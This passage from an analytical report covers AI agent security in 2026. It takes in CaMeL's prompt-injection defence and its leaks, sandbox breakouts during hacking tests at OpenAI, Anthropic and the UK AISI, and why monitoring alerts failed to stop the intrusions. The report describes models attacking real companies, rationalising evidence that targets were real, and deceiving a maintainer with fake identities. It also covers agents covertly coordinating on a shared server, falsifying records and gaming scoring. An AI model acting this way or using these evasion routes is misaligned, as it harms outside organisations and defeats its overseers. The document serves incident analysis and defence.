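The second row shows the gap the DeepMind researchers found. Using two models protects the sequence of actions, but an attacker can still change the data those actions use. In terms of the Wi-Fi case, CaMeL writes down what one part needs from another (an address the policy permits) and checks it each time, instead of relying on the model to provide it.

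None of this requires the quarantined model to resist manipulation. In the second row, the attacker has fooled the model completely, but the document still stays where it is. This illustrates Leveson's point that designers can build a safe system from unreliable parts.

### The price of CaMeL and its remaining leaks

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks that people might give an assistant, such as paying bills and answering messages, and 629 tests of whether an injected instruction succeeds. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL defense completed 77% of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended system. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

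That threat model has deliberate gaps. CaMeL controls only actions, so an attacker can still put false statements into a document and mislead a user who asks for a summary. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as a weakness, because users may paste in text that someone else wrote. The design also has difficulty when the outside text contains the task itself. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever a client's latest email requests, the privileged model cannot write a plan without the email's contents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading.

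The CaMeL paper also reports that side channels remain, and it demonstrates two. In the first, an attacker causes an error that stops the program, and whether it stops may depend on private data. The second comes from decisions that depend on private data. Suppose a plan sets a reply to "no", changes it to "yes" if a confidential report mentions layoffs, and sends the reply to an outsider. If the report mentions layoffs, the interpreter runs the line that changes the reply and tags the result as confidential. Otherwise, it skips that line, so the reply "no" goes out without the tag and the outsider learns that the report doesn't mention layoffs.

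*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines this second leak and points out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete. CaMeL's designers call formal work a "crucial direction" for the future. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the system to groups of cooperating assistants and inherits the same leak. Because an attacker cannot write the plan, the leak can occur only if the user makes a request whose plan happens to have the right form. This gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than an assistant that may obey any sentence in an email.

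Narisetty and colleagues have the more general worry that researchers have mostly tested CaMeL and similar systems on fixed lists of attacks. The same method had made the twelve earlier defences look strong. CaMeL was not one of those twelve, although five of its ten designers helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore tried an adapted attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, at 2.6%. The assistant also completed only 27.1% of its tasks, down from 45.2%. The result is only mildly encouraging, because the researchers tested one small model and one style of attack, and they work for a company that builds this kind of defence. There is still good reason to expect such systems to last longer than filters, because persuasive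 wording can change what a model does but can't affect a rule that compares an address with a list.

### Products in 2026

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove, and several companies now restrict it. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data away. OpenAI keeps its claim about the mode narrow, and its help page warns that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode for people at higher risk. Willison approves of the design but infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not protect people against a determined attacker.

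Anthropic limited which web pages its Claude chatbot could open. Claude could visit an address if the user had typed it or a search had returned it, which stopped attackers from getting Claude to make up an address that contained private data. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, showed in July that a hostile website could use its own links to learn the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed Claude's ability to follow such links. The rule had worked as written, but it protected private data only if the links in a page did not depend on anything secret.

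Lists of approved addresses have failed in products from different companies because the designers approved an address without making sure that only trustworthy people could receive data there. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft service. Salesforce's list included an expired web domain, which researchers could register. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker could also have an account.

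Many products, like CaMeL, ask the user to approve risky actions. This assumes that users read the question. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers using its programming assistant, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most of these questions with automatic checks, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic made it the default on most plans in August. Willison agrees that it is better than constant questions but notes that the other 11% would have gone through.

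Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against three Anthropic models succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of this kind is probably below about 0.4%. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the rate could be as high as 4%. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand, which rules out one reason the older defences had looked too strong. Attackers who know how auto mode works could still invent an attack that the 72 scenarios did not include.

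Willison would like to believe the result but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any such mode could catch a malicious software package if a project's ordinary set-up instructions included installing it. He responds by looking for ways to run assistants without any data or tools that could do harm.

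## AI test sandboxes that reached real companies

AI companies depend on sandboxes most heavily when they test how well their models can hack. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during such tests and broke into real companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

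### Why the safeguards were off

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a piece of data, called the flag, on a machine in a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. The result helps the company judge how much damage a criminal could do with the model, and therefore what safeguards the model needs before release.

Testers switch off the classifiers that block hacking, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a model that scored badly lacked the skill or had been blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, although they kept their safety training. Safety training offers limited protection in such a test, because the task is to attack a computer. OpenAI also turned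 off its production classifiers.

That leaves containment to do most of the work:

> The model cannot reach the internet from its sandbox.
> Therefore the test cannot harm anyone outside.

This argument is better than the hospital's, because a sealed sandbox would block nearly every way for a program to harm outsiders. Anthropic accepts that testing without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." But the argument's first premise was false at Anthropic, and at OpenAI it was true only of direct connections.

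### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular is an outside company that builds hacking tests for AI developers. In its tests for Anthropic, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access, so Claude did not have to break out of anything to get online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. The failure was in how the prompt and the machines fit together. The prompt was accurate only if Irregular's machines were sealed, and neither company had carefully checked every path to the internet before the tests began.

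After OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30 it announced that in six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, so the company widened it to about 481 million and found no other case as serious.

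| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Explained them away as part of a simulation |
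| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually accepted them and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth by September |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most damaging because the database held several hundred rows of the company's real data. The involvement of 15 systems in the Mythos 5 case was probably less serious than it sounds, because Anthropic later concluded that they all belonged to security firms, which install new packages in their own sandboxes to check for malware. Containment also failed at one of these firms, whose sandbox leaked credentials that Claude used to enter the firm's live database.

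Claude attacked real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but the rate could be far higher among runs where it had an open connection and no reachable target. Claude usually went looking for other targets when it couldn't reach the intended one, and in most runs it may have had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had no reliable process for confirming that a sandbox was sealed, and it did not tell Claude in its prompts which systems were off limits.

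### OpenAI's shared package server

OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct access to the internet and given each one a separate container, a closed-off space for running programs. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI used a commercial product called Artifactory to run an internal server that fetched packages for them. Many agents used the same server with the same credentials.

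The sandbox was secure only if the server fetched nothing but packages and the agents could not use it to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, point out that the product was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

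Both assumptions had already failed in May, when agents in training left notes for each other on the server and used it to reach the internet. In late June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the server. After it went down on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the vulnerable routes it had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and found another way to leave notes. The repairs had blocked particular routes, but agents that were supposed to be isolated still shared a server.

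Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, ran their own code on 41 server workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version, also took part.

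ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could apparently have cheated without attacking Hugging Face.

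The premise about routes failed here. The agents had no direct internet access, as claimed, but a permitted service gave them an indirect route, as in EchoLeak.

OpenAI's threat model was also too narrow, because it covered agents that made unauthorised connections but not hundreds of agents that shared discoveries and searched for unknown flaws together. Wijk and colleagues report that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. As with the combinations of models that Jones and colleagues studied, testing one agent at a time would have understated the danger.

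The independent investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the sandbox. OpenAI set the investigation's period, and the questions it agreed on with the investigators did not cover how effective its safeguards were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run the main model, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The account of how the containment failed therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

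### Deliberate internet access at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

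In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

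The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, as intended, and none of them tried to break out. But isolating AISI's own network does not protect a volunteer who maintains software elsewhere. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. The mistake was assuming that the threat model was complete, when it had not included agents deceiving strangers to solve a puzzle.

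Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they may not have been. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so the nine runs may reflect fewer than nine separate decisions to take unsanctioned actions.

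### Whether to blame the set-up or the model

On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. An alignment failure means that the model itself does not reliably act as people intend. Anthropic argued that Claude could reasonably treat real companies as imaginary because it had been told it was in a simulation. On this view, the instruction to hack them was no worse than an instruction to shoot someone in a video game.

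That defence depends on what Claude believed, and the evidence for this was mostly Claude's chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about Claude's beliefs. By then it had run several experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript, which pointed to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

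The researchers showed the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the systems were real and nobody had asked Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 had described the results as simulated in 72% of its actions, so it had not just ignored the question.

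The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing the evidence. When they restarted it just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs either way. If the model had attacked mainly because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks.

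When a plainer warning in the data stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This partly supports Anthropic's first diagnosis, since accurate information could stop the attack. But Mythos 5 required far more certainty than a careful person would before leaving a stranger's computer alone.

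The internal research model stopped its attack by itself, which made it look better in July. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the test. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI reached similar conclusions in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated copies of the UK test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were imaginary. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case.

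The UK incident also makes it harder to put all the blame on a bad set-up, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does admit that errors in some prompts made the task seem solvable only by going out of bounds, and that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

Both diagnoses can be right because an incident requires two things to happen together:

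P(harm) = P(a route is open) × P(the model attacks through it, given that it is open)

Suppose, for illustration, that testers accidentally leave a route out of the sandbox in one run in 1,000, and that the model attacks real systems in one-fifth of those runs. A programme of 100,000 runs would then produce about 20 attacks. Sealing every sandbox would prevent all 20, and so would using a model that never attacked outsiders. Each attack requires both the open route and the model's behaviour, so neither alone is the cause.

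Whether a company tries to fix the sandbox or the model still matters. Engineers can check before a test whether a machine has an open connection, but nobody has a comparable check for how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. None of its hacking tests had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that could not be solved within the permitted bounds. However, a better-behaved model would protect outsiders even when engineers had overlooked an open connection.

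The two factors in the formula are harder to separate in OpenAI's case, because the models opened the route themselves. OpenAI's agents also had less excuse than Claude. Wijk and colleagues found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, so they had not simply mistaken a real company for a fictional one. The agents joined in because they thought it would help the other agents cheat.

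Faults in training environments can also make a model more likely to attack. OpenAI found that models had earned rewards in training for reaching their goals through tools and systems they were not supposed to use. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. That model had also trained while agents could use the package server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. An operational fault in one sandbox may therefore have taught the model to look for faults in later ones.

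Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports a link between cheating in training and later attacks. However, the model was exposed to far more faulty environments than a production model normally would be, and another language model simulated all the results of its actions.

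*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. These positions are compatible, because a company can design its sandbox as if the model were hostile and still doubt that the sandbox will contain it.

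### OpenAI's 100-fold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from its products instead of the simpler prompts it uses to evaluate research models. The production prompts encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

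If the result holds up, it strongly supports the view that safety depends on the whole system, because the software and instructions around the model made a very large difference. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this far. Its report attributes the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, in another.

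The size of a reduction also isn't enough to determine how much risk remains. In a hypothetical case where 20% of agents compromised infrastructure under the simple prompt, a 100-fold reduction would leave 0.2%. That would be reassuring for a user with one agent, but a test with 20,000 agents would still have about 40 offenders. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Even one offender can be enough if other agents can use what it discovers. One agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

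People who blame the set-up can point out that the production system would probably have prevented most of the behaviour, while those who blame the model can reply that it should not need a special prompt to leave another company's servers alone. The production result is more relevant to OpenAI's customers. But the production system did not protect Hugging Face, because the attacking agents were not running in it.

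### Changes to the test environments

Anthropic paused its hacking tests in July and has since resumed them under new rules, which it also asks outside testers to follow. Under these rules, sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation and give the model a supervised chance to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test. This check is useful, but a failed escape attempt is evidence only about the methods the model tried. On July 9, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the package server.

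Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the old sentence was false, the model had a reason to interpret a real website as part of a simulation. The new sentence is an instruction that applies whether or not the machine can reach the internet.

Anthropic's own experiments suggest that an instruction can lose its effect over time. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, then restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came last, in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder. An instruction at the very start might work better, since the model would not yet have begun an attack. But the original run lasted 1,881 actions, so the effect would have plenty of time to fade.

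Both Anthropic and AISI now want testers to confirm that each task can be solved within bounds, which should remove one of the main pressures to cheat. Confirming this will be difficult for some tests. Wijk and colleagues note that, in ExploitGym, it can be hard to determine whether a particular flaw is exploitable.

OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment and stopped using the model behind most of the attack. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which isolate a program from the host computer more strictly than containers do. Network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of computers each restrict what the code can reach. The two sets of controls are meant to work independently, so that a flaw in one does not disable the other.

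Some high-risk work can still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. This is safer than an open connection, but the service is again shared and linked to the outside. In May, agents used OpenAI's existing web service to write files to Hugging Face with credentials that other people had left exposed online. The new arrangement will be only as safe as the limits on what the service accepts and where it sends what it accepts.

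AISI is adding finer network controls to its hacking tests and will require staff to justify internet access rather than grant it by default. It has not ruled out internet access, because a test without it may underestimate what a criminal could do with the same model online.

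## Monitoring alerts that did not stop an AI intrusion

A leak in a sandbox does less damage if somebody notices it and stops the test. Companies therefore monitor their models as well as confining them, and an argument from a good monitor might go like this:

> Our monitor raises an alert for 95% of dangerous runs.
> Therefore we will stop almost every dangerous run before it does harm.

But an alert by itself stops nothing. Five things have to happen:

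1. The company records what the model does, and the monitor reads the record.
2. The monitor raises an alert.
3. Somebody understands what the alert means.
4. Somebody with the authority to stop the run decides to stop it.
5. The run ends before the harm occurs.

The 95% describes only the second step.

### How a 95% detector becomes a 38% safeguard

Each step can succeed only if the earlier ones did, so the chances multiply. The figures in this table are invented.

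| Step | Chance of success if the earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 90% | 90% |
| Alert | 95% | 85.5% |
| Understanding | 80% | 68.4% |
| Decision to stop | 80% | 54.7% |
| Stopping in time | 70% | 38.3% |

The company stops only 38% of dangerous runs in time, although no single step looks terrible. A perfect detector would raise the total to 40%, while improving the last step from 70% to 90% would raise it to 49%. The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, because each figure in the middle column is the success rate given that the earlier steps succeeded.

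An intrusion that lasts for weeks may set off several alerts, which gives the company more chances to stop it. With three independent chances, each with a 38% probability of success, the company would stop about 77% of such intrusions. But people who misread the first alert because they misunderstand what the models are doing will probably misread the next two as well.

A more sensitive detector can also make the later steps harder. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are dangerous, and the monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Responders then get about 100 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones. Checking them all at half an hour each takes about 55 hours, and after a few dozen false alarms a tired responder may dismiss a real one. Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because even a model that does exactly what the testers want looks like an attacker.

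### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI published a detailed timeline of the weeks when its agents used a shared package server to leave each other messages, reach the internet and attack Hugging Face. It shows that different steps failed at different times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not recognise the wider danger | Understanding |
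| June 27 | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Decision to stop |
| July 5 | An alert led responders to signs that agents had taken over the package server | Repaired the server and resumed tests on July 7 | Understanding |
| July 8–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | Alert |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Asked the next day whether its own data was affected | Alert |
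| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Stopping in time |
| July 20 | Its agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face | None, but the attack had ended a week earlier |

The detector worked on June 27, and so did much of the investigation. It detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Staff still advised against stopping, so a better detector would not have changed the outcome that day. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but the staff may have thought that probing a network was normal in a hacking test. In fact,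 agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, and the first break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

On July 5 the responders had the authority to act, and they took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server's maker. However, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although one OpenAI team had seen it in May and the company's on-call staff had found it on June 27. Anderson had found a similar communication gap in banks, few of which had software to pass their security modules' warnings to someone who could act. The OpenAI responders repaired a compromised server, but the larger problem was that agents in separate tests were cooperating. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, and the agents soon made another.

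No alert came during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents. The agents in the tests wrote openly about what they were doing without any monitor reading it.

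Some employees had apparently seen this gap. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a September New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during testing. According to the report, executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said no new security measures followed. If their account is right, OpenAI was warned about the monitoring itself, and the people with the authority to extend it chose not to.

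Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring systems were inadequate and did not alert the researchers running the test. This fits the events of July 8 to 13 better than those of June 27, when a tool raised an alert and people decided to let the run continue.

The alert on July 19 did lead OpenAI to stop the tests, but the agents accomplished a great deal first:

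| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine under the package server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The stolen secrets included credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool, but the theft shows how one break-in could disable both a barrier and the monitor meant to detect when that barrier fails.

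Part of the delay came from the third step. The alert concerned odd activity by internal accounts, and responders connected it to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:03 they did not yet know what to stop. They also had no reason then to connect it with Hugging Face, and did so only on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation.

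Stopping all work with that family of research models took even longer. OpenAI had reports by July 23 that the work had ended, but it later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI describes its own responsibility a little differently in two documents it published on the same day. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in the accompanying post that they "should have".

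### Who has to prove what after an alert

On June 27, the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. OpenAI has since reversed this default for the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. Responders now have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and building tools to halt all runs of a given type at once.

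This rule could have helped on July 19. If it had covered the security tool's alert, and if responders had known which runs to pause, they would have paused them by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Both are big assumptions. The rule helps responders make a better decision faster, but someone still has to find the source of the problem.

Pausing by default also makes every false alarm more disruptive, which gives busy people a reason to dismiss alerts. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged training environments in which models could cheat, but the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. The flawed environments then stayed in training longer than they should have.

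Another solution is to remove people from the urgent steps. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier for its internal hacking tests that looks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. If this works as designed, the share of dangerous runs it stops will be close to the share it detects, at least among the runs it covers. But a false alarm also ends a legitimate task. In a test, that usually wastes some computing time, but a company might not accept it in a product that customers rely on.

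### Monitors tested on old transcripts

Both companies later checked which of their monitors would have caught the incidents.

| Monitor | Result on the old transcripts | Why it had not helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | Not used in these tests |
| OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitors | Would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face | Earlier versions did not cover these tests |
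| Anthropic's new live classifier | Reliably caught the behaviour | Built after the incidents |
| Anthropic's classifiers against hacking | Would have blocked all three incidents tested | Switched off for hacking tests |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have stopped two of the three | Not used in hacking tests |

Anthropic also found that one offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most.

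These results are encouraging, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. The classifiers against hacking caught every incident partly because they reacted to the test's instructions, which describe an attack, so they would have blocked a well-behaved model too. When researchers scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers detected hacking, which the testers had asked for, but the testers needed to know whether the model was hacking the wrong target. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off in such tests because they flag so much.

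Auto mode would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, compared with 66% of Mythos 5's and 55% of Opus 4.7's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions tell it to allow. After three blocked actions in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, but most developers in Anthropic's experiment with permission requests did not refuse a dangerous command.

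Such tests are easier to pass in hindsight. When OpenAI reviewed its old transcripts, it improved its monitors' ability to find kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. It is sensible to learn from an incident, but a high score afterwards is weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for either monitor. Without one, detecting the attack doesn't show that a monitor can distinguish attacks from ordinary runs, because a monitor that flagged every run would also have detected it.

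The transcripts come only from incidents that the companies found, so the test leaves out attacks that escaped every search. The transcripts also can't show what a model would have done after a block. Anthropic restarted some runs from the point where auto mode would have intervened. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Anthropic ran too few of these experiments to determine how often a model would eventually have got through.

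Replaying a transcript mainly tests whether a monitor would have raised an alert. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, which matters because a day is long enough to stop a test. But staff had two weeks' warning on June 27, and the break-in still happened. The extra alert would have protected Hugging Face only if the people who received it had understood it and acted differently from the people on call in June. The 30-minute rule makes that more likely, but testing the monitor alone can't show that they would have done so.

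### Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's monitoring gave it no warning of its own incidents. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but in general it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It eventually found seven runs in which Claude had attacked real organisations. If Anthropic had sampled 5% of its runs at random (the actual share isn't public), it would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven. Reviewing that transcript would still not have stopped the attack, because the run would already have ended.

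Anthropic acknowledges that it began looking properly only after OpenAI's disclosure. It wanted to report quickly, so it used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. The agent missed the set that contained the January incident, and Anthropic noticed this only in August, while gathering material for METR.

The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

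Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The known cases may also have been easier to find because the researchers already knew what they looked like. As with Anthropic's two-stage filter for chats, the search misses any incident that either stage overlooks. The wider search is still much better evidence than the first one, mainly because it depended less on Anthropic's assumptions about which tests could reach the internet.

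### The value of the records

Monitoring still helped considerably in these cases. The alert on July 5 exposed a serious flaw in a commercial product, which its maker could then fix for other customers. The alert on July 19 ended an intrusion that had reached OpenAI's cloud systems and might otherwise have gone much further.

The records were even more valuable. Hugging Face used its logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which had failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The outside investigators could work out why the agents had attacked only because OpenAI had kept the agents' messages and reasoning. Anthropic withdrew its first, milder explanation of its incidents after experiments that started from saved transcripts. A company that kept no such records could truthfully say it had found no incidents, and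 it would look safer than OpenAI or Anthropic.

The two accounts of the OpenAI incident don't quite agree on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. The investigators could also compare the transcripts with other evidence, including the message board.

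Good records also stay useful for a long time. The organisations that Claude broke into in January learned of the intrusion only after Anthropic found the transcript in August. The transcript still showed which password Claude had used, which settings it had changed and whose personal information it had read.

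## Contractors and employees with legitimate access

An insider is harder to monitor than an intruder, because most of what an insider does is part of the job. Insiders at an AI company may be able to use an unreleased model, copy its weights, or learn how the company builds and runs its models. Preventing one of these does not prevent the others. At Anthropic, outsiders reportedly used a restricted model with a contractor's help, and at Google an engineer took technical documents. Neither case required stealing weights, so the weights could have been secure throughout both.

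### Outsiders with access to Claude Mythos Preview

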